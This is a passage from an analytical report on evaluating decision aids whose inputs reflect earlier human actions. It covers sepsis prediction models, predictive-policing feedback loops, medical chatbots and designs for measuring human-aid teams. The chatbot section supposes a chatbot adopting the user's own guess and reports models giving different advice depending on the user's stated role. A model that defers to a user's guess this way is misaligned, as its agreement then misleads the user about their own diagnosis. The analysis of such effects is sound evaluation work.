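The model has prevented 144 deteriorations but looks much worse on three of the four measures. Its apparent predictive value is close to that of the expert's device in the plant, but the other three measures change differently in the two cases. When an operator prevents faults without the device's help, the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same and silence becomes more reliable. When people act on the warnings themselves, the hit rate and false alarm rate seem to get worse and the reliability of silence does not change.

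Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed mathematically that the absence of a warning remains as reliable as before, as long as the model affects treatment only through its warnings. They also took a published model for hospital records and simulated doctors treating more of the patients it flagged, varying how well the treatment worked. The more often doctors treated and the better the treatment worked, the less accurate the model appeared, although its predictions had not changed. In further simulations, when treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the apparent hit rate was off by about 40% of its true value and the apparent predictive value by about 65%.

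They propose estimating how many events the model prevented and counting those as correct warnings. In the hospital example, adding the 144 prevented deteriorations to the 36 that occurred gives 180 correct warnings out of 260, the true predictive value of 69%. The correction worked well in their simulations, but they knew how the simulated data were generated. A real hospital would have to estimate the treatment's effect from its records. That estimate would be wrong if an unrecorded factor influenced both who got treatment and who deteriorated, and no test can rule out such a factor.

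A randomised trial avoids that problem. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) considers programmes such as follow-up calls to discharged patients at high risk of returning to hospital. Testing the model only on patients who got no call would leave out most of those at high risk. Pausing the calls would also solve the problem, but staff couldn't do their usual job. If the hospital chooses at random who gets a call, it can measure the model's accuracy on the patients who get none. The paper also gives a way to use data from the patients who were called, by reweighting them to resemble a group without calls.

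Averaging the results from both groups can provably lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. If calls help some patients much more than others, a model that gives those patients the highest scores loses the most apparent accuracy, because the calls keep them from returning. The hospital might then choose a model that flags patients whom a call cannot help.

An easier precaution is to record how often clinicians follow the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if they follow it closely, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign of success. But clinicians may also be closely following a model that really has got worse, so the hospital also needs to know whether patients are doing better.

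A prediction model can remain accurate even when using it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now wants to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model distinguishes them from the other patients better than before.

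In a simplified setting, with two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in the model's ability to rank patients by risk implies:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If ranking improves | If ranking gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
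| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The first row describes most warning systems, and for these a fall in accuracy can be a good sign. The researchers also proved that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has changed nothing and is useless for deciding on treatment. Hospitals rarely treated everyone or no one before they started using a model, so the table shows what can happen but is not a rule for interpreting a particular hospital's figures.

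Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent records, which can make matters worse. In the hospital example, only 14% of flagged patients in the new records would deteriorate. A model trained on those records would rate such patients as fairly safe, and if doctors then stopped treating them, the deterioration rate would return to 69%.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation of this problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. The researchers held the hit rate at 90% and measured specificity, the share of harmless cases in which a model gives no warning. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A model for predicting death that was built after the hospital had begun using one for kidney injury lost 8% to 15%. Two models in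 use at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. No method of updating worked in every case, and the researchers concluded that hospitals may have to record when a model influenced a patient's care so that later developers can account for it.

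## Aids that read the operator's earlier decisions

Hospital models influence what doctors do, and their predictions depend partly on what doctors have already done. When a doctor's order for a test raises a patient's sepsis score, the warning may well be correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. Crime forecasts and chatbots can also repeat their users' earlier decisions back to them.

### What the sepsis figures measured

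Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and a score of six or more triggered an alert.

According to the University of Michigan, the model could identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time when all its predictions counted. This is not the share of patients it judged correctly. The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For each patient they took the highest score before a cut-off, and then they moved the cut-off earlier:

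| Which predictions count | AUROC | Hit rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient leaves hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Those before the first order of any kind that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had already developed sepsis, so it is a poor measure of early warning. The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood of very ill patients). Of the alerts the model gave before any of these orders, 5% were true. Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, staff could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

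### How much came from the doctors' orders

Clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases. An earlier cut-off removes the orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion, but it also leaves the model with less information of every kind. The typical sepsis patient had only 22 orders on record when the first sign of treatment appeared, compared with 79 by the time she met the criteria.

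To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions made before the criteria were met to 0.51 for those made before the first order. The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The comparison model's fell by 0.09 without access to orders, so the remaining 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall is a rough estimate of how much its accuracy depended on them. This could be an underestimate, because nursing scores may also reflect a suspicion of sepsis.

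The scoring method may have exaggerated the fall for both models. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours. If all those hours count, a patient without sepsis has many more chances to get a high score. This might be how a model ends up below 0.5.

The study is still good evidence that the first version gave doctors at this hospital little help, but weaker evidence that the model had mostly been copying their decisions.

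### Why quick doctors make the model look worse

The right way to test whether an aid gives clinicians new information is to score only the predictions it makes before the clinician acts, but this is difficult because good clinicians act early.

Suppose a patient starts to deteriorate at 8:00, the model's score reaches the alert level at 10:00, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 13:00. If a quick doctor orders a blood culture at 9:00, the test counts the model's warning as too late. If a slower doctor orders it at noon, the test counts the same warning for the same patient as a success because it came two hours before the order.

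The result therefore describes what the model adds to a particular group of doctors. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs that information, but the figure may not hold if its own staff are slower or less experienced. Anyone comparing two models should test them on the same patients under the same doctors.

An order is also an imperfect sign of suspicion. Some doctors routinely request a lactate test. Others may suspect sepsis for an hour before they order anything, and meanwhile ask a nurse to check the patient more often, so the extra checks appear in the record before any order does. One precaution is to try several cut-offs. Kamran and colleagues found that the AUROC was 0.61 before an order for fluids but 0.53 before an order for a blood culture, which they suggest is because doctors order cultures when their suspicion is strong.

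Records cannot show which patients the doctors would have missed. A more direct test would be to ask doctors at set times which patients they suspect, and then check whether the model correctly flags any patients they did not suspect.

### The second version of the model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and repeated the comparison with clinicians' first orders:

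| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Typical lead over that order, when the warning was correct | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Predictive value when the model catches 60% of cases | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

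The second version barely loses accuracy when the cut-off moves to the clinician's first order, and it outperformed the first version at every site. Some of the contrast with the earlier study comes from differences in the patients, though. Wong and colleagues included people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to distinguish from someone with sepsis. With these patients included, even the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before the criteria were met.

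A second problem, which is harder to remove, is that the doctor's decision is part of the outcome as well as the input. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors miss a case entirely, the patient counts as healthy and a correct warning counts as a false alarm. If a false warning persuades a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient may count as a case, which makes the warning look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They found that sepsis was no more common after the new version arrived, which makes it less likely that false warnings added many cases, although the first version had already been giving alerts.

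The model can also depend on clinicians to order a test it needs. The analysis at Michigan excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis because they met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores calculated without a blood count.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently, so no clinician saw its scores and alerts could not influence the results. Across 198,494 visits to hospitals in Massachusetts and nearby, its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and it did not fall when they counted only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics were ordered. This gives limited reassurance that the model does not depend on those orders, because the study dates the onset of sepsis under Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics,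 so the cut-off could have removed few predictions.

Their results under another definition, SEP-1, are more informative. American hospitals use SEP-1 for quality reporting, and it dates sepsis from signs of inflammation and organ failure. The AUROC under SEP-1 fell only slightly when it was limited to predictions made before the same orders. This is probably the best evidence so far that the second version does more than reflect doctors' suspicions.

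Before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. This is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. Even so, the model may not have been using the lactate orders. In the same comparison, the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when sepsis is more common among the patients, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. The remaining patients may therefore have been sicker overall, and patients who are all quite ill are harder to rank.

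The way staff handle alerts affects accuracy too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version on 31,951 stays in three ways:

- Taking one top score per patient gave an AUROC of 0.86.
- Judging predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.
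- Muting the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals allow, gave 0.53. An early false alert can silence a later one that would have been true.

The hour-by-hour result is lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 that the other two studies found for individual predictions over the next 8 or 12 hours. Unlike this hospital, the hospitals in those studies had trained the model on their own patients.

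The Michigan results on the first version are still relevant. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used that version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. TechTarget reports that a review of studies up to that month found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model.

These figures don't measure whether patients do better. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares one health system before and after clinicians could see the model's scores. After the change, 1.21% of hospital stays ended in death, against an expected 1.82%. The study was not randomised, and the second period lasted only four months. Patients received fewer antibiotics and had less sepsis in that period, so they may have been less ill.

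### Crime records that follow the patrols

Police find crimes where they patrol. If a forecasting system learns from what they find, it can keep sending them back to the same streets even when crime is just as common elsewhere. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues call crimes that police find "discovered incidents" and crimes that residents phone in "reported incidents."

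They model the system as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a crime record, red for one district and black for the other. Every day goes as follows:

1. The system draws a ball at random and sends an officer to the district of that colour.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the system adds another ball of the same colour.

Even if the two districts have equal crime rates, the system has no tendency to move toward an equal split of patrols. If it starts with one record for each district, either district's long-run share of the patrols is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%, depending on luck in the first few days. With 50 records each, the share will usually end up between 40% and 60%. If past policing left 60 records for one district and 40 for the other, the split stays at 60 to 40 on average, however long the police patrol.

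If the crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In an invented example, officers find a crime on 10% of their visits to North and 20% of their visits to South, and the system starts with 50 records for each. Ensign and colleagues assume that police should divide their time in proportion to crime, so South should get 67% of the patrols. The table ignores chance variation:

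| Patrols so far | South's share, with the records as they are | South's share, with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 57% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 63% |
| 25,000 | 90% | 66% |
| Eventually | 100% | 67% |

The uncorrected system reaches the right answer soon after 1,000 patrols and then goes past it, because districts with more patrols also produce more records.

The correction discards some of the crimes that officers find. If South gets 90% of the patrols, the system drops 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in North. The remaining counts are proportional to the crime rates. A police force could filter its records this way before giving them to a commercial product, without access to the product's code. The system learns more slowly, however, because it discards much of its data.

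Ensign and colleagues tested this correction using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The ordinary urn model eventually sent every patrol to a district that should have received 57% of them, while the corrected model settled near that share. They also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial system. Its split of patrols varied widely from run to run, but with the correction it fluctuated around the right split.

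Such a system can take years to reach its end state. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the second eventually gets every patrol. If both started with 50 records, the second would on average have only 60% of the patrols after about 67,000 patrols, or about nine years at 20 a day. A system that discards old records gets there faster, because each new record counts for more. For districts this similar, though, a bias in the original records may matter more than the runaway.

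The correction also requires data on where officers actually went. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) could not establish whether officers had spent their free time in the areas PredPol recommended, and the few police departments that answered could not say much about the results. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) points out that the predicted risk itself may also affect how much crime officers detect. If they look harder in an area marked as dangerous, dropping records in proportion to patrols would remove only part of the distortion.

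### Which crimes feed the loop

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) give the main reply to this work in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They say that most place-based systems rely on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, rather than on arrests, the data at issue in this work. Any loop would then lead police towards places where residents call for help. Brantingham and Mohler have an interest in the matter because they founded PredPol, according to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020).

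The urn model gives the reply some support. Ensign and colleagues derive the share of patrols each area ends up with when the records also include residents' reports, which come in whether or not an officer visits. In the example of North and South, South's correct share is 67%. It ends up with 100% if the records contain only officers' finds, and 73% if finds and reports have equal weight.

Officers' finds may actually make up a much smaller share of the records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures that attribute about 80% of recorded crimes to reports by victims and witnesses and about 6% to police on the scene. If officers' finds were 6% of the records in the example, South would settle within one percentage point of its correct share. The developers therefore seem to be right that the loop is weak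 for burglary. Drug offences are different because they seldom have a victim who calls the police. Mohler, Raje, Brantingham and colleagues accept in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* that a model of PredPol's type can amplify biased arrests.

Critics answer that residents' reports are biased too. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* argues that the problem remains whether a model uses arrests, citizens' reports or both, because the share of crime that is documented varies between neighbourhoods. In Kensington, for example, police were more likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents than from white working-class ones, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

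Uneven reporting is a real but separate problem. It makes the forecast wrong from the start, but the error need not grow with each patrol. Discarding officers' finds does not correct it, and Ensign and colleagues say that their solutions may fail if reports do not follow the true crime rates. Clean data does not rule out bias either. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, used synthetic crime records and found that the choice of model can create biased loops by itself.

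The best field evidence comes from the developers' trial in Los Angeles, which ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst. The method was assigned at random, and the officers did not know which one had been used. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

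The trial used reported burglaries and car crime, so it cannot show what would happen with drug arrests, and the researchers advise pessimism about those. It also provides little evidence about a loop that builds up over years. The maps alternated between two sources from day to day, for eight months at most in any division, and the trial compared an algorithm with analysts who were also looking for crime hotspots.

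### What patrol systems do now

Some vendors now design their products to avoid this feedback loop. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter, which suggests areas to patrol. The company's *ResourceRouter Crime Modelling Policy* (2023) has a diagram labelled "Enforcement Bias Feedback Loop", in which patrols lead to discovered crimes that go back into the model. The policy excludes most minor offences from the model and says that the model should not create its own data. According to the *ResourceRouter FAQs*, the product uses no arrest data, limits how often it sends officers to the same place, and logs the time and place of patrols. An evaluator would need such logs to apply the correction.

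These are the company's own statements, and they do not entirely agree. The policy allows the model to use vandalism, while SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Fact Sheet* (2023) says the company excludes it because it can create feedback loops. In Worcester, Massachusetts, officers visit each suggested area three times per shift for 15 minutes, according to police quoted in *What is ResourceRouter?*, from the local newsletter Worcester Sucks. Officers who spend that long on a street could well record some vandalism that nobody had phoned in.

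Researchers running a field experiment in Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), also chose serious offences, partly because their reporting depends less on whether police are present. But there is also demand for riskier forecasts, of offences whose reporting depends more on police presence. The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* describes an American government contest, with over $1.2 million in prizes, whose categories included street crime such as drug offences.

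Gulf News' *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (2026) describes a newer platform that maps incoming emergency reports, identifies places with repeated fights or thefts, and helps the police decide where to send more patrols. An evaluator should ask whether the incidents those patrols find go into the same map as calls from the public.

### What the user tells a chatbot

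A chatbot's medical advice depends on what its user types, and someone who does not know which symptoms matter may leave out the decisive one. Suppose two people have the same headache, which became unbearable within a minute. The first tells the chatbot about the sudden onset, and it advises her to go to hospital at once. The second mentions only a bad headache after a stressful week, and it suggests rest and a painkiller. That would be good advice for nearly everyone who sends such a message, but it is dangerous for the second person. Testing the chatbot with a complete case description would not reveal this error.

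What users say about themselves also changes the advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented the same mental health cases to 41 language models, written as if a patient, a caregiver or a clinician were asking. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to patients and caregivers and in 66% of their answers to clinicians. Clinicians who asked about therapy or medication got this recommendation 56% to 58% of the time. All 41 models gave it less often to clinicians than to patients and caregivers.

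This shows that the output depends on the user, but not that the accuracy does. A psychiatrist doesn't need a chatbot to refer her to one, so the right answer may be different for her. The danger is that a patient who words her question like a professional, perhaps because she has read a lot about her illness, may not be told to see a psychiatrist.

A user may also state her own guess, as in "I think this is a migraine", and the chatbot may adopt it. In an example with invented numbers, the user answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. The chatbot is right 80% of the time when it does not rely on her guess, and its errors are then unrelated to hers.

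| How often the chatbot adopts her guess | Accuracy of the chatbot | Chance that they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 90% |
| Half of the time | 75% | 78% |
| Always | 70% | 70% |

When the chatbot adopts the user's guess half of the time, its accuracy falls by only five percentage points, but its agreement should reassure her less than half as much. In the last row, she learns nothing by asking. A sepsis alert prompted by the doctor's own order has the same weakness, because the doctor may mistake it for a second opinion.

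Koyuturk and colleagues' survival-ranking experiment fits this pattern but cannot confirm it. To measure the effect of a stated guess, an evaluator could give a chatbot the same case with a correct guess, a wrong guess and no guess. To separately measure the effect of what users disclose, the evaluator could compare the chatbot's answers to the full case description with its answers to messages that real users write after reading it.

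### Checks for a hidden human decision

The same approach works for all of these aids. The evaluator lists the information the aid reads, identifies who had to make a decision before that information could exist, and looks for a cut-off or a split in the data that removes the influence of that decision.

| What the aid reads | Human decision it may contain | Cut-off or data split |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for tests and treatment | A doctor already suspects the illness | Count only predictions from before the first order, and compare the fall with that of a model that cannot read orders |
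| A diagnosis used as the correct answer | A doctor chose to test and treat | Repeat the test with a definition that does not require those orders, or have physicians review a sample of records |
| Alerts that staff can mute | Someone judged an earlier alert to be false | Score the alerts with and without the muted periods |
| Crimes that officers found | Someone sent a patrol there, and officers looked closely | Separate officers' finds from residents' reports, and weight the finds by patrol time |
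| Crimes that residents reported | A resident chose to call, and the police chose to record it | Compare areas that are similar in other respects, or compare the records with a survey of victims |
| A user's description of her symptoms | She chose what to mention | Compare the full case description with users' own messages |
| A user's stated role | She chose how to present herself | Give the same case as a patient and as a clinician |
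| A user's stated guess | She has already reached a tentative conclusion | Give the same case with a correct guess, a wrong guess and none |

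## Measuring the performance of user and aid together

People who use a decision aid usually do better than people without one, but worse than they would by always accepting the aid's answer. With an action-dependent aid, this gap may not mean that users should trust the aid more, because some of the errors come from what they did before the aid gave its answer.

### The usual finding

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when the person alone was better than the AI alone, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better.

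Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which an AI got 73% right in two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People get only about half of the ship task right without help, so people using the ship aid would normally do worse than the aid alone. In Meyer and Kuchar's model, too, a user with a much better aid can do much worse than the aid alone after even a small error in how much weight to give it.

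Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2026 analysis of generative AI, which covered an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI did better when they and the AI handled separate parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. Only 9% of the results came with a score for the AI alone, so most researchers don't collect the figure they would need to tell whether the person is adding anything.

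Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis had conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 trials and no practice. People who got explanations from the AI but no such feedback performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Those who got both performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty around this estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied the feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

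Feedback may be less useful with an action-dependent aid. The participants in the ship study had feedback, and half of them also had explanations, but they still did worse than the aid. Someone who steers carelessly in a trial and sees the aid fail may conclude that the aid is poor, when the failure is evidence about her steering.

### Why "the aid alone" has no single score

For many aids, the score of the aid alone is easy to define. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 people whether two faces belonged to the same person and showed them the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which was set to be 95% accurate. Participants could not change the images, so anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 95%. Most people improved with the verdicts but on average still scored below 95%, and this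 shortfall must have arisen after they saw the advice.

The ship aid's accuracy depends on who steers and how. In the two-ship illustration, its accuracy after six moves ranged from 50% to 99.9%, depending on how often the user ran alongside the patrol ship. If a user and the aid together scored 90%, an evaluator could report that they scored 40 percentage points higher than the aid or about 10 points lower, depending on the steering used to measure the aid's accuracy.

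An aid-alone score should therefore come with the strategy, the number of moves and the scenarios.

The problem also affects chatbots. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 test questions into tasks for people to solve in conversation with one of two language models. The models' accuracy when they answered the questions directly did not predict the accuracy of people using them.

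### Splitting the loss in the ship study

The ship study has three scores that fit together as steps:

| Who steered | Who named the ship | Correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated strategies, about 24 moves | The aid | 94% | |
| Participants, about 16 moves | The aid | 87% | −7 points |
| Participants, about 16 moves | Participants who saw the highlight | 75% | −12 points |

The 7-point loss came from how participants moved and when they stopped. Trusting the aid more could not have recovered it, because by then the aid was highlighting the wrong ship. The 12-point loss arose when they used the advice.

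The compliance figures show what happened in that last step. Participants followed about 89% of the correct highlights and 71% of the wrong ones. In 100 trials, this works out as follows:

| | Participant agrees | Participant disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 78 | 9 | 87 |
| Aid is wrong | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Participants lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting correct highlights. They could have gained at most 4 points by rejecting wrong highlights, and only if they then always picked the hostile ship from the other five. They must therefore have named the hostile ship in 78% to 82% of trials.

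The reported score of 75% is lower because a correct answer needed both the ship and its behaviour. Patton and colleagues define accuracy this way in their text, although one figure caption mentions only the ship. The results support the definition in the text, since participants followed correct advice in 78% of trials and so must have found the right ship at least that often. When they had the right ship, they named the right behaviour 93% of the time, so they probably had the right ship in about 81% of trials (0.75 / 0.93).

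A fair comparison for the ship alone is therefore 81% against the aid's 87%. Using the advice badly accounted for a loss of about 6 points, roughly the same as moving and stopping, and the other 6 came from a question that the highlight gave no information about. These figures could be off by a point or two because the published percentages are rounded averages over participants.

The 7 points lost before the advice are harder to interpret. The 94% is an average over three simple strategies, so participants might have gained more than 7 points by steering very well. The article does not give the simulated accuracy after 16 moves. If it was 90%, stopping early accounts for about 4 of the lost points and the choice of directions for about 3. If it was 85%, participants steered better than the simulated strategies and lost points only by stopping early.

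The article also does not state at which move the researchers measured the 87% accuracy. If the figure describes the highlight on the screen when participants stopped, the split above holds. If it is an average over all moves from the sixth onwards, the last highlight was probably more accurate. If that highlight was right 91% of the time, for example, participants would have lost only 3 points through how they moved and when they stopped, and about 10 through how they used the advice.

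### The same split for medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, collected what is needed for a similar split. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do about it. Some participants could consult one of three chatbots. The researchers also gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly. The table shows how often each chatbot named at least one relevant condition:

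| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants' own final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. On average, accuracy therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before participants received the advice and by at least another 34 afterwards. People who used other sources, such as an internet search, did better than those who used a chatbot.

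Neither loss is entirely the users' fault. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important information, but the chatbots also misunderstood some messages. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right, so a user who wanted to follow the advice still had to choose between conditions.

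Llama 3 did best with the full scenarios and Command R+ did best with real users, although the differences between the three chatbots with users were within the margin of error. These are older models, and a newer one might prompt users for the missing symptoms.

### Four scores instead of three

An evaluator can measure these losses directly by separately varying who acts and who decides. Either the user or a reference strategy (a fixed, stated way of acting) makes the moves, and either the user or the aid makes the final choice. Whenever the user decides, she sees the aid's advice. Here are invented results for two crews:

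| Who acts | Who decides | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 75% | 75% |
| User | Aid | 77% | 93% |
| Reference strategy | User | 91% | 76% |
| Reference strategy | Aid | 94% | 94% |

Both crews fall short by 19 points, but for different reasons. Crew A uses the advice well but steers so badly that the aid is often wrong. Crew B steers almost as well as the reference strategy but ignores good advice. A conventional study would miss this difference because it would report only the top and bottom rows.

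Each comparison answers a different question:

- On the user's own moves, the gap between her score and the aid's is what she loses in using the advice.
- When the aid decides, the gap between the reference strategy and the user's moves is what her moving and stopping cost the aid.
- When the user decides, the gap between the reference strategy and her own moves shows whether different moves would help her as well as the aid. The counting aid remembers every step, but a person might find it hard to follow six ships on a course with constant turns.

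Any comparison of the user's moves with the reference strategy's reflects differences in both direction and number of moves. The evaluator can separate these by stopping the reference strategy after the same number of moves as the user made in each trial. The remaining difference is in direction, although the user may have decided when to stop based on what her own moves had revealed.

Compared with an ordinary experiment, this design requires only one additional group of people, who watch the reference strategy and decide. When the user steers, one set of trials measures both her score and the aid's, and a simulation is enough to measure the aid's score under the reference strategy. To reliably detect a difference such as 87% versus 94%, the evaluator needs about 270 trials in each condition, and more if each person contributes several, because one person's trials tend to resemble each other.

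### Running the aid silently

A visible aid can change the moves it depends on. To measure how much, the evaluator can also run the program in the unaided trials, where it ranks the ships after every move but displays nothing.

Patton and colleagues could have run the aid silently in the eight unaided trials at the start of each session, but they report no score for it there. Participants made more moves in those trials. If the silent aid had been right in 91% of them, the fall to 87% in the aided trials would suggest that the highlight encouraged people to stop before the aid had enough evidence. A better design would mix aided and unaided trials in random order, so that practice could not explain the difference. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model silently in a similar way.

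Silent running also shows how often the user and the aid are wrong in the same trials. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) describes a person and an AI as sharing blind spots when they err on the same items. Suppose the user alone is right in 50% of trials and the silent aid in 87%. If their errors are unrelated, she is right in half of the trials in which the aid is wrong, so perfect judgement about whom to believe would give the right answer in 93.5% of trials. But if both are wrong in 12% of trials, perfect judgement would give only 88%. Errors could easily overlap this much on a course parallel to a patrol ship, and changing the course would then be more useful than teaching her when to distrust the aid.

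### Replaying one user's moves to another

Someone who watches a reference strategy sees different moves from someone who steers. She can also give the screen her full attention, but she doesn't know what each turn was meant to test. To separate the effect of steering from the effect of the tracks, the evaluator can record a trial in which one person steers and replay it to a second person, who only watches and then names the hostile ship.

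If the second person does better than the first on the same tracks, steering probably took attention that the first person needed. If the second person does worse, the first probably benefited from choosing the moves, for example because she knew which ship she was testing.

Replay can also show whether participants who agreed with a wrong highlight would have picked the same ship without it. The evaluator could show the same recordings to two groups, one with the highlight and one without. If 71% of the group with the highlight picked the wrongly highlighted ship, and 60% of the group without it picked the same ship, the highlight would account for only 11 of those 71 percentage points.

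The viewers should be new to the trial, because the person who steered may remember her answer. Viewers cannot test their own suspicions, so their scores do not predict how well they would do if they steered. They may also be less attentive if they know that nothing depends on them, and paying them for correct answers would help.

### Accuracy by number of moves

A single average doesn't show how much the aid's accuracy depends on how many moves the user makes, so evaluators should report accuracy after each number of moves. They have to be careful about which trials they compare, because users stop early when a trial looks easy.

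In an invented example, users stop after 10 moves in 60 easy trials and after 20 moves in 40 hard ones:

| | Easy trials | Hard trials | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy after 10 moves | 95% | 60% | 81% |
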